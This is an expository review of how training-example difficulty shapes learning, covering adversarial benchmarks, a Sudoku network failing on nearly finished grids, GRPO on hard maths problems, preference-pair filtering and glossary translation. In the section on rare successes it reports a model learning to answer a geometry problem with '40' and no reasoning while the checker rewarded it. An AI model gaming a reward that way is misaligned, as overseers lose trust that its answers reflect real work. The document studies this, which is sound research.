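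*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) gives theoretical reasons to doubt that more rounds will always help. It analyses an idealised process in which workers find every kind of input the current model gets wrong, and designers mix these errors with the original data and the errors from earlier rounds. Each new model may still err on a share ε of the mixture. If the original data resemble the target, a majority vote of the first three models has an error of order ε², so a 5% error could shrink to something like 0.25%. After that, progress can stop because later models may fail on inputs that earlier ones got right. For example, once the mixture has twenty equal parts, a model with a 5% error rate could get everything in one part wrong, and that part could be the original, ordinary data. If some labels are wrong, mislabelled examples also make up a growing share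 of what workers collect. These are worst-case results, so they don't contradict the steady gains over twenty rounds on ten paragraphs.

The studies also differ in which questions they kept. Bartolo and colleagues trained only on questions that had fooled the model, like the fooled set in the randomized study, and training on either set led to clear losses on ordinary questions. Wallace and colleagues trained on every hypothesis with a confirmed label, whether or not it had fooled the model. Nie and colleagues also kept the failed attempts, and fewer than one in ten of their training pairs were confirmed to have fooled the model. Their data is therefore more like the random set, which did much less harm.

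In contrast, Nie and colleagues found that, with equal amounts of data, confirmed successes were much more valuable for training than unconfirmed examples, especially in later rounds. But the Adversarial NLI test sets contain only confirmed successes, which favours training data selected in the same way, and the unconfirmed examples were also more likely to have wrong labels. No study has yet compared successes, random attempts and ordinary questions over many rounds with every label checked. Such a comparison would show whether keeping the failed attempts is enough to prevent the losses.

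## Networks trained on extreme Sudoku that fail on nearly finished grids

Adding ordinary questions to a training set protects accuracy only on the kinds that designers think to add, and designers can easily overlook a kind that seems trivial. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small network that learned Sudoku from 1,000 puzzles and their solutions. It solves more than half of a large set of very difficult puzzles, but it sometimes fails on a grid with one empty cell.

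The intended rule in Sudoku is to fill a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A grid can be easy because it needs little searching even though most of its cells are empty, like a newspaper puzzle for beginners, or because it is nearly finished. HRM has trouble with the nearly finished grids.

### Where the puzzles came from

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced the network and its dataset, Sudoku-Extreme. They pooled 1,149,158 puzzles from sources they call easy with 3,104,157 from collections that Sudoku players consider exceptionally difficult. They used 90% of the pool for training and 10% for testing, and made sure that no test puzzle was a rearranged version of a training puzzle. For their main experiments, they reduced the training set to 1,000 puzzles.

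They did not select only puzzles that simple techniques fail to solve. About 27% of the pool came from the easy sources, including a collection that, by their own account, elementary techniques can solve completely. They describe no step that tries a simple technique on each Sudoku puzzle and discards the ones it solves, though they do describe a filter for their maze dataset that keeps only mazes whose shortest path is longer than 110. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) describes the Sudoku puzzles as selected to require long chains of deduction, but that description fits only the difficult sources.

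To measure difficulty, Wang and colleagues counted how often a solver program called tdoku had to undo a guess. The extreme puzzles averaged 22 undone guesses each, compared with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a recent set of hand-made puzzles. This count measures how much search a puzzle needs, so it is closer to the everyday sense of "hard" than to the heuristic-defying sense.

All the puzzles have mostly empty cells. Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用*, report an average of 55.8 empty cells out of 81. The easy sources would not have supplied nearly finished grids either, since nobody publishes puzzles with only one empty cell.

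### A hidden state that should settle

HRM does not fill in a grid cell by cell. It keeps a hidden state z, a large array of numbers, and revises it repeatedly. Write x for the puzzle, θ for the network's weights and F for one round of revision, which Wang and colleagues call a segment. Each segment computes

z(i+1) = F(z(i), x; θ),

and an output layer then reads a complete grid of 81 digits from the new state. Within a segment, one part of the network updates quickly and another slowly. This division seems to matter little for Sudoku, since Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that recurrent networks with a single state did about as well.

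In the standard test, the network runs 16 segments however early it finds the solution. A correct answer after two segments therefore has to survive fourteen more updates. It will survive if the state has reached a fixed point z\*, which the update leaves unchanged:

z\* = F(z\*, x; θ).

The training method also relies on fixed points. Ordinary training would trace the effect of each weight back through all the earlier updates, which takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues trace it back through only the last update of each part of the network. To justify this, they differentiate the fixed-point equation, which gives

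dz\*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ, where J = ∂F/∂z.

Here I is the identity matrix, and J describes how much a small change in the state affects the next state. The inverse equals I + J + J² + …, and the "one-step gradient" keeps only the first term. If z were a single number, the approximate factor would always be 1. The exact factor would be about 1.11 for J = 0.1 and 10 for J = 0.9, so the approximation would be far too small in the second case.

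After every segment, Wang and colleagues compare the network's answer with the full solution and adjust the weights. The next segment starts from the state the last one reached, but its gradient does not flow back into earlier segments.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) objects to this method mainly because the state is unlikely to have reached a fixed point when the approximation is applied. HRM makes only four internal updates first, and the state was still changing even in the longer run that Wang and colleagues plotted.

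### Solved after two segments, then spoiled

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested whether HRM's state settles. Their network was trained on augmented copies of 1,000 extreme puzzles, with the digits relabelled or the grid rearranged, and it solved 55.0% of the extreme test puzzles. Karasawa and Ichikawa got almost the same result, 55.08%, with the publicly released network. On these puzzles, HRM did settle, and later segments did not change the answer once it had found the solution.

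Ren and Liu then took completed grids and emptied one row or one cell. HRM kept its answer stable on only about 75% of these grids. They do not report the number of grids tested or separate figures for rows and single cells, so the 75% is a rough estimate.

A nearly finished grid takes little work to solve. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) prints an extreme puzzle with 23 digits filled in and 58 cells empty. The top row of its solution is 8 5 2 9 4 3 7 1 6. If only that row is erased from the completed grid, the first column still contains 4, 7, 2, 3, 1, 5, 9 and 6, so its top cell must be 8. The same check on the other columns fills the rest of the row, and each cell can be filled without first filling any other.

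Ren and Liu show what HRM did with another grid that had one empty row:

1. After the first segment, the whole grid was correct.
2. After the second segment, it was still correct.
3. In later segments, the hidden state kept moving and the answers became wrong.

HRM's updates involve no randomness, so if the state after the second segment had been a fixed point, every later answer would have been the same.

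Stopping after two segments would have given the correct answer on that grid. But on another grid, with a single empty cell, HRM was wrong after every segment. This can happen because HRM writes out all 81 cells, and nothing forces it to copy the 80 digits already in the puzzle.

### The missing states between puzzle and solution

Ren and Liu blame the failure on the combination of the training data and the one-step gradient. HRM is trained on extreme puzzles, which start almost empty, and their complete solutions, with no partly solved grids in between. They contrast this with diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images by training on images with many different amounts of noise.

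The one-step gradient trains each segment separately to reach the full solution, so it doesn't supply the missing states. HRM can produce intermediate states itself once a segment leaves a partial solution for the next one to finish. Ren and Liu argue that this happens too late in training, and with too little control, to make the network stable.

A nearly solved hidden state and a nearly finished puzzle are different inputs to the network, and this explanation conflates them. The puzzle x stays the same in every segment, so an extreme puzzle still has more than 50 empty cells when the hidden state already contains the answer. Completed grids appear in training only as targets. HRM had evidently learned to keep a correct answer unchanged when x was an extreme puzzle, but this did not always carry over to a nearly full x. This fits the earlier point that training data without easy inputs do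 not constrain the network's behaviour on them.

The training schedule may also contribute. HRM learns when to stop working on a training puzzle and move on to a new one. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, it trains on the average Sudoku puzzle for fewer than two segments. It therefore gets little practice at leaving a finished answer unchanged, though apparently enough to do so on extreme puzzles.

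### Adding a partly filled copy of each puzzle

To fix this failure, Ren and Liu copied each training puzzle once and filled in a random share of the copy's empty cells with the correct digits. They then trained HRM on both the originals and the copies.

They report that the failures on very simple puzzles and the drift away from correct answers both disappeared. Accuracy on extreme puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%, so the easier examples did not reduce accuracy on the hard ones and may have improved it.

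The 4.9-point gain is harder to interpret than the end of the failures on easy grids. Ren and Liu report no control run with the same number of extra extreme puzzles, so some of the gain could come from having more training data. Extra puzzles with 56 empty cells would be much less likely to fix errors on grids with one empty cell.

Their headline figure of 96.9% on extreme puzzles depends on two further methods that both make HRM solve each puzzle several times and take a vote. One gives HRM nine relabelled versions of the puzzle, and the other uses ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. The table gives accuracy on extreme puzzles in per cent.

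| Method at test time | Without partly filled copies | With partly filled copies |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Vote over ten saved networks | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Vote over relabelled puzzles | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both kinds of vote | 85.4 | 96.9 |

Voting accounts for most of the rise from 55.0% to 96.9%, though the partly filled copies add 11.5 points when both kinds of vote are already in use. Voting helps because HRM settles at a fixed point with a wrong answer on some extreme puzzles, and a new attempt may avoid that point. The failure on nearly finished grids is a different problem, since HRM finds the right answer there but doesn't settle on it.

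The gain from relabelling is also evidence about which rule HRM learned. Swapping every 3 and 7 in a Sudoku puzzle swaps the 3s and 7s in its solution and changes nothing else. A network that had learned the intended rule in full would solve both versions or neither. HRM often solves only one, even though its training included relabelled puzzles.

After the repair, HRM's hidden states followed nearly identical paths on grids with the same cells empty, even when the digits differed. Ren and Liu suggest that HRM had learned more general rules. But voting over relabelled puzzles still added 18.5 points on extreme puzzles, so HRM was far from treating the digits consistently there.

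### How much is due to the data

Ren and Liu report that the failures on nearly finished grids disappeared when they changed the mix of training puzzles but kept HRM's architecture and one-step gradient. This is the best evidence that the training data caused the failures. If they are right, neither the architecture nor the one-step gradient prevents HRM from handling these grids.

HRM did not fail on easy puzzles in general. Karasawa and Ichikawa tested the released model, trained on 1,000 examples from Sudoku-Extreme, on 100 hand-made puzzles from Sudoku-Bench, and it solved 98. These puzzles need much less searching than the extreme ones but have almost the same number of empty cells, 55.7 on average. HRM took an average of 3.3 segments to solve them, and its answers then had to stay correct through the rest of the 16 segments.

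HRM can therefore settle on an answer to an easy puzzle if the grid is about as empty as those it trained on. The hand-made puzzles have 46 to 58 empty cells, while the grids that Ren and Liu describe have one or nine. Neither experiment tests grids in between, so it isn't clear how full a grid has to be before HRM becomes unreliable.

Architecture and training method affect accuracy on extreme puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network and computes the gradient through a full cycle of updates. After training on 1,000 extreme puzzles, it solved 87.4% of the extreme test puzzles. With a one-step gradient, the same network solved 56.5%, close to HRM's score. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* reports that a later solver reached 96.54% after training on 1,000 extreme puzzles without augmentation. However, a network can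 do well on extreme puzzles and still fail on a nearly full grid.

Work on TRM's stability has the same limitation. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of TRM on 1,000 extreme puzzles for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. One version found 875 solutions, lost 16 of them along the way, and recovered all 16 by the end. The other found 919 and kept them all. Both versions also solved all 100 of the hand-made puzzles within the usual 16 steps. TRM looks very stable in these tests, but HRM also kept its solutions to extreme puzzles. Krishna and colleagues did not test nearly finished grids, so their results don't show whether TRM shares HRM's weakness.

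They also found that tdoku's difficulty count was a poor guide to which puzzles a network fails to solve. The puzzles that the first version never solved had a median count of 20, compared with 27 for those it solved within 16 steps. Adding puzzles with low counts to the training set would therefore not necessarily add puzzles that are easy for the network. It also would not supply nearly finished grids unless the designer checked the number of empty cells.

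Training can also improve stability without new kinds of puzzle. Huang and colleagues started the hidden state at random values during training and added noise to its updates, so the network had to reach the solution from many states. With many more updates and repeated attempts at test time, their network solved 99.8% of extreme puzzles. This training might also help on nearly finished grids, but it varies the hidden state and not the puzzle x, which changes when someone fills in more cells.

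Part of the failure comes from HRM's design. HRM can overwrite the digits given in the puzzle, so even when only one cell is empty, it can also get the other 80 wrong. The solver in *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps the given digits fixed, so it can get only the empty cell wrong. Fixing the given digits in HRM would not guarantee a correct answer, but it would prevent errors in those digits whatever the training data.

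Mazes offer some evidence that a lack of easy training examples isn't the whole explanation. Ren and Liu report that HRM solved 74.5% of its test mazes and that it failed on the others mainly because it didn't settle. The test mazes were of the same kind as the training mazes, so a lack of easy ones can't readily explain these errors. However, the scoring may exaggerate the problem. Krishna and colleagues found that TRM's final answers differed from the reference path on 212 of 1,000 mazes, but 191 of those answers were valid paths and 75 were as short as the reference. If HRM sometimes moved from one good path to another, it would be marked as having lost the solution.

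A direct test would train solvers on grids with one range of empty cells and test them on grids with another. *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) uses a design like this, with 30 digits filled in for training and 17 to 40 for testing, but even its fullest test grids have 41 empty cells. To separate the effects of data and architecture, researchers would need to train both HRM and TRM with and without the partly filled copies, then test them on nearly finished grids.

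On present evidence, HRM fails on easy grids mainly because its training set contained no nearly finished ones. The difficulty of the training puzzles may have little to do with it, since a set of beginners' puzzles with 50 empty cells each would also lack nearly finished grids. Wang and colleagues did not select examples that defeat a heuristic, so the case is clearer evidence of the danger of leaving a kind of easy input out of training than of any harm from such selection.

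## Hard problems in the training of language models

HRM learned Sudoku from its training set alone, so it had no way to learn about kinds of grid missing from that set. A pretrained language model, however, can already answer many easy questions before training on hard ones. Training on hard problems might improve its answers to the easy questions, leave them unchanged or make them worse.

Hase and colleagues (2024) tested transfer in the opposite direction and found that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard test questions as those trained on hard data. If this held in general, designers would have little reason to collect hard examples, which are more often mislabelled.

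### Difficulty measured by thousands of models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute that claim. They think that earlier studies disagreed partly because many of them relied on people's ideas of what is difficult. Their own measure uses published results from more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks:

- ARC: school science
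- GSM8K: school arithmetic
- MATH: competition mathematics
- MMLU-Pro: expert knowledge in many subjects
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH): a mixture of reasoning tasks
- MuSR: puzzles set in long stories

They estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty β, chosen to fit the results under the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

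A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and a 27% chance if the question is one unit harder. A question therefore counts as hard if most models fail it, whether or not they fail because of a heuristic.

The resulting ranking is only weakly related to human judgements of difficulty. One question in the hardest tenth of ARC is meant for third-graders. It asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, and two models with 70 billion parameters or more got it wrong. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH.

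Kordi and colleagues sorted the examples in each benchmark by difficulty and split them into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They then measured how fine-tuning changed each model's accuracy on the other nine bins.

Transfer between bins weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, the largest Qwen model did well on other easy bins after training on the easiest one, but much worse on the harder half. On BBH, training on the hardest bins left the same model worse at easy questions than it had been before fine-tuning. On ARC, almost nothing changed in either direction. On GSM8K, Qwen models showed moderate transfer and Llama models very little.

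The BBH result is direct evidence that training on hard questions can make a pretrained model worse at easy ones, but the cause is less clear. The easiest questions in BBH include one-line logic such as "( not True ) and True and False", and harder questions tend to be longer, so the hardest bins may contain different tasks as well as harder versions of the same ones. Kordi and colleagues did not train a model on a random tenth of the benchmark, which would have shown how much this kind of fine-tuning hurts performance regardless of difficulty. Bad labels seem to be a minor factor, at least on GSM8K, where they found five in the hardest bin, less than 4% of its questions.

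### Training on one level of mathematics

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort MATH problems into five levels, from direct use of a basic rule (Level 1) to reasoning from axioms (Level 5). They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on one level at a time with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right.

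They found that models trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones, while models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. They call this "downward compatibility". The table gives percentage accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of problems from each level.

| Model and training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 97.5 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 77.5 | 50.0 |
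| 7B, trained on Level 1 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 82.5 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| 7B, trained on Level 5 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 52.5 |
| 3B, before training | 92.5 | 87.5 | 77.5 | 65.0 | 22.5 |
| 3B, trained on Level 1 | 97.5 | 82.5 | 75.0 | 72.5 | 32.5 |
| 3B, trained on Level 5 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 47.5 |

Most of the 7B model's apparent downward transfer was ability it had before training. It already solved 97.5% of the Level 1 problems, and training on Level 5 left that score unchanged. The 3B model gained more, including 10 points on Levels 3 and 4, so training on hard problems seems to have helped it with medium-difficulty problems.

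These gains are uncertain. All the scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only 40 problems per level, so a 10-point gain would be four problems. Chen and colleagues also used accuracy on this test set to choose which saved version of each model to report. The 3B model's starting score on Level 5 looks unusually low, since it solved 43.5% of the Level 5 problems in the training data. The tables are good evidence that reinforcement learning on hard mathematics did not reduce accuracy on easy problems, but much weaker evidence that it increased accuracy on them.

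### Why one study found losses and the other did not

The training method is a more likely explanation for the difference than the base models, because both studies used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, the 7B model scored 68.8% on MATH before training and 74.0% after reinforcement learning on the full training set. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its score to 23.6% when the training data were question-and-answer pairs, and to 42.0% when they were worked solutions from another model. Kordi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on MATH's own solutions made every model worse, so they replaced many of those solutions with correct solutions sampled from language models.

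Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to produce text it might never have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning makes some of its existing outputs more likely. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each method moves a model. The researchers predicted the outputs of several published models by assuming that outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights. The prediction error, measured as KL divergence, was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, but 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained with supervised fine-tuning. The supervised models' internal features had also changed more. The published models also differed in their training data, so the training method may not account for the whole gap.

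The measures of difficulty also differ. Gemini's levels describe the reasoning a problem requires, whereas item response theory ranks questions by how often models fail them. Kordi and colleagues took their MATH problems only from the dataset's own top difficulty level, so even their "easy" mathematics may have been fairly hard by Gemini's standards. The loss they report on easy questions came from BBH, which mixes tasks, while Chen and colleagues trained and tested on a single subject.

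### Why reinforcement learning needs some successes

Chen and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for problems with checkable answers. For each problem, the model writes a group of N attempts. Attempt i gets a reward r_i of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) gives the advantage of each attempt as

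A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ is the average reward in the group, σ is its standard deviation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every advantage is then 0/ε = 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. With one success among eight, the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. With four successes, each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has −1.

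A problem is therefore useful only when its group is mixed. If the model solves the problem with probability p, this happens with probability

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N.

| Success rate on the problem | Chance that 8 attempts are mixed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 98% | 15% |

The average size of the advantages in a group is also largest when half the attempts succeed. Designers therefore often select problems that are moderately hard for the model being trained, regardless of how hard a person would find them.

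By this standard, the "hard" problems of Chen and colleagues were close to ideal. Before training, the 7B model solved 52% of the Level 5 training problems and 95.5% of the Level 1 problems. They used groups of five attempts per problem, so at the start of training, at most 94% of Level 5 groups and 21% of Level 1 groups could, on average, contain both correct and incorrect attempts. This may be why Level 5 gave better results, regardless of the kind of reasoning the problems required.

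Under the formula, if a model follows a heuristic on every attempt, examples that defy the heuristic have no effect, because the model fails on them every time. In supervised training, the same examples would have a high loss and a strong effect, because the label gives the correct answer. GRPO can therefore teach the intended rule only if the model sometimes departs from the heuristic on its own.

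### Tests of easy, middling and hard subsets

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) grouped training problems by how many of eight attempts a model got right. Problems were "easy" if the model solved them every time, "hard" if it never did, and "medium" otherwise. For Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, training on medium problems gave the largest gains and training on hard problems gave the smallest. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on all three groups.

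A model trained on the full data scored 72.2% on MATH-500, a standard test set, and one trained on the hard subset scored 65.0%. Their averages over five mathematics tests were 36.7% and 30.9%. The hard subset is smaller than the full data, so the scores alone can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of having less data.

*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters did better on Level 4 MATH problems when trained only on Levels 1 to 3 than when trained on all five levels. In a size-matched control, training on a random subset gave worse results than training on the full dataset, so the smaller amount of training doesn't explain the gain. The apparent contradiction with Chen and colleagues may be due to model size, since a problem that the 7B model solves half the time may be almost impossible for a 1.5B model.

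A problem's difficulty also changes during training. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) followed 1,495 GSM8K problems through a GRPO run. The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%, but about half the problems ended with a success rate at least 12.5 points from where it started. For slightly more than half, the success rate reversed direction by that much at least once. A filter that runs only once, before training, will therefore keep some problems that soon stop being useful.

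### Making unsolved problems usable

*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) found that a 7B model failed all 64 attempts at 595 of 5,586 MATH problems. In *Cog-DRIFT* (2026), training directly on problems that the model had failed 64 times gave little or no improvement. The model may still be able to solve such problems, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would fail 64 times in a row about half the time. But at that success rate, a group of eight attempts would include both successes and failures less than 8% of the time.

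*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the same obstacle in a synthetic task where hard problems require four difficult decisions. After three passes through the data, plain GRPO scored 99.1% on easy problems and 0.0% on hard ones. A version that gave the model hints during training scored 99.5% on hard problems without hints at test time, and its accuracy on easy ones remained high. It needed an average of only 7.4 successful hinted solutions per run, because the same few decisions recurred across problems.

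Several other remedies bring hard problems closer to medium difficulty. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, starts each attempt with part of a correct solution, adjusts the length of that part to keep the success rate near 50%, and gradually withdraws the help before training ends. With the same amount of computation, a model with 0.6 billion parameters trained this way was more than twice as accurate on held-out hard problems as one trained with plain GRPO. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reverses its hard problems, giving the model the answer and asking for one of the numbers in the question. This raised the average score on the five tests from 30.9% to 36.9%, about the same as training on the full data.

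### Rare successes that reward bad reasoning

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, especially on hard problems, where a larger share of correct answers are guesses. Suppose a model that fails to reason its way to an answer still guesses correctly 2% of the time. On a problem it can solve properly in half its attempts, about 2% of the rewarded attempts are guesses, compared with about two thirds on a problem it can solve properly in 1% of attempts. Filtering a dataset concentrates label errors in a similar way.

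When only one answer in a group of eight succeeds, GRPO gives it seven times the weight of each failure. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) points out that GRPO limits how much it can reinforce a rare success in one update. This limit slows the learning of good solutions but also reduces the damage from a lucky guess.

Two studies have looked for such false successes. *FAPO* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct answers from various language models. The flaws were most common on problems with low success rates, as expected from the example. During a training run, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30% even as accuracy rose.

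*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) sampled new continuations of correct attempts by two newer models with 30 billion parameters, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3. For short, correct attempts at hard problems, the continuations reached the right answer as little as 74% of the time on average. If the original reasoning had determined the answer, the figure should have been close to 100%. The study also found promising reasoning in many attempts that GRPO would penalise for ending in a wrong answer.

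*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained a separate model on each of thirty problems, of which ten were easy, ten medium and ten hard. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems also improved accuracy, but others reduced it to well below that of the original model.

In one harmful case, the model learned to answer a geometry problem with "40" and no reasoning, and the checker rewarded it. Other harmful problems had wrong labels. In one, the task was to find the total cost of taking nine pills a day for 14 days, but the recorded answer, $41, is the cost for one day. A model therefore gets no reward for the correct answer, $574, but full reward if it doesn't multiply by 14. The paper does not report what share of the harmful problems had wrong labels, so it can't show how much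 of the damage would remain in a clean dataset.

### Coverage of new problems and forgetting of old ones

Nguyen and colleagues found both a benefit and a drawback of training on hard problems. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH and removed the problems it still never solved. They then sorted the rest by success rate and trained a new copy of the model on only the hard ones. This set is narrower than the "hard" subset above because it includes only problems the model solved at least once after the initial training.

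They measured coverage, the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. The table gives the results in per cent and includes a second model as a check.

| Model and training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen, all problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen, easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Qwen, hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
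| Llama, before training | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama, all problems | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama, hard problems | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage better than training on the full dataset, but it raised coverage above the starting level in only three of the six comparisons. Those gains were about a point or less, and Nguyen and colleagues ran each setting once. The main reason to prefer hard problems here is to avoid the losses that came with easier ones.

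When Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen on the hard problems for four times as long, its coverage and its average accuracy on MATH-500 fell, but it kept solving more of the problems the original model had never solved. They conclude that the model was forgetting how to solve easier problems while it learned harder ones. They saw the same pattern in a small image network trained mostly on a few common digits. Reinforcement learning on the rare digits helped at first, but the loss on the common ones rose steadily.

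Chen and colleagues would probably have missed a late decline of this kind, because they kept the saved version with the best overall score. Stopping early may partly explain why their models did not lose accuracy on easy problems.

These experiments did not test the strongest models of late 2026. Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026, but their language models date from 2024 and have about 3 billion parameters. A stronger model would find most of the same MATH problems easy, so the results are a better guide to relative difficulty than to which problems a designer should use now.

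### Difficult pairs in preference training

In preference training, a pair of responses is difficult if the model cannot reliably identify the better one. Gao, Li and colleagues (*Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, 2025) measured difficulty by the loss on held-out pairs. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO and computed its loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this for three splits, averaged the losses for each pair, kept the easiest 50% of pairs and trained a final model on those.

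Dropping the difficult half of the pairs raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard set of prompts from 12.5% to 28.9% for a Mistral model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for a Llama 3 model. Larger models could use more difficult pairs. In a separate test on a smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model.

Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed what the model can learn and are not mainly labelling errors. To test this, they reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs, which did not help. But this test could detect errors only if most of those labels were wrong, because if 30% were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong. They also tried correcting labels with a separate model that scores responses, which raised the Mistral win rate only from 12.5% to 13.1%. This is better evidence for their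 view, although the scoring model also makes mistakes.

Their filter does roughly the opposite of adversarial filtering, and it could strengthen a shortcut. Suppose the better response is usually the longer one. The models that score the pairs will learn to favour length, so pairs in which the shorter response is better will have a high loss and the filter will delete them. Length then predicts the label even better in the remaining data. Gao and colleagues did not test for this, but they acknowledge that their final models tend to write longer responses. Correcting for length shrinks the gains in win rate from 16.4 to 12.0 points for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama 3. Most of the improvement survives, but the win rate doesn't measure how the model handles pairs in which length is misleading.

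In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues define the difficulty of a pair of responses by the gap in quality between them. To remove other influences, they assume access to a perfect judge of quality. Training on easy pairs, which have large gaps, consistently gave better results than training on hard pairs, especially for smaller models. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset. The advantage of easy pairs remained when the researchers made the quality estimates noisy.

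Tie training, described earlier, showed that pairs with no gap can be useful. The two results are compatible because they concern different goals. A pair with a large gap shows the model what makes a response good, while a tie with random labels discourages it from relying on features that don't matter. Ordinary near-ties do neither well, since their labels usually favor one response without a strong reason.

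### A glossary task where hard examples helped

Hard examples did much better in a translation study, *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026). The model receives a text and a glossary, and it must use the glossary's translation of each listed term. An example is hard if the model misses at least one of the required terms when translating without the glossary. In most respects this is the heuristic-defying sense of "hard", where the heuristic is to translate as usual and ignore the glossary, and the intended rule is to follow it.

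Liao and Melero trained six versions of a 7B model. Each training set contained the same 682,431 examples of other translation and language tasks, plus about 76,000 glossary examples. The sets differed only in the share of glossary examples that were hard. They tested the models on translation from English into German, Spanish and Russian, and the glossary data included none of these three directions.

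| Hard share of glossary examples | Correct terms (%) | General translation score (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.7 | 66.5 |
| 25% | 86.7 | 67.4 |
| 50% | 86.3 | 67.0 |
| Random sample | 88.5 | 67.1 |
| 75% | 89.2 | 67.4 |
| 100% | 89.9 | 67.2 |

Increasing the share of hard examples from zero to 100% raised accuracy by 11.2 points without reducing general translation quality. Most of the gain came from the increase to 25%. This is strong evidence that examples a model can answer without reading the glossary are poor at teaching it to do so.

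The benefit of filtering is much smaller. A designer without a filter would use a random sample, which was only 1.3 points worse than the fully hard set. About 52% of the examples in the source data were hard, so the random sample should have performed much like the 50% mixture, but it scored 2.2 points higher. Each score comes from one training run, and this gap suggests that chance differences between runs could be as large as the filter's advantage. Liao and Melero report that the 1.3-point difference is statistically significant, but their test accounts only for the choice of test sentences.

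Several features of the task make the usual failures less likely. The intended rule is simple, because the correct term is in the prompt. Reversing the heuristic would rule out the model's usual translation but not determine which word to use instead. The hard examples also contain easy terms, since a sentence counts as hard if the model misses even one term. Glossary examples made up only about a tenth of the training data, so the model continued to train on ordinary translation throughout.
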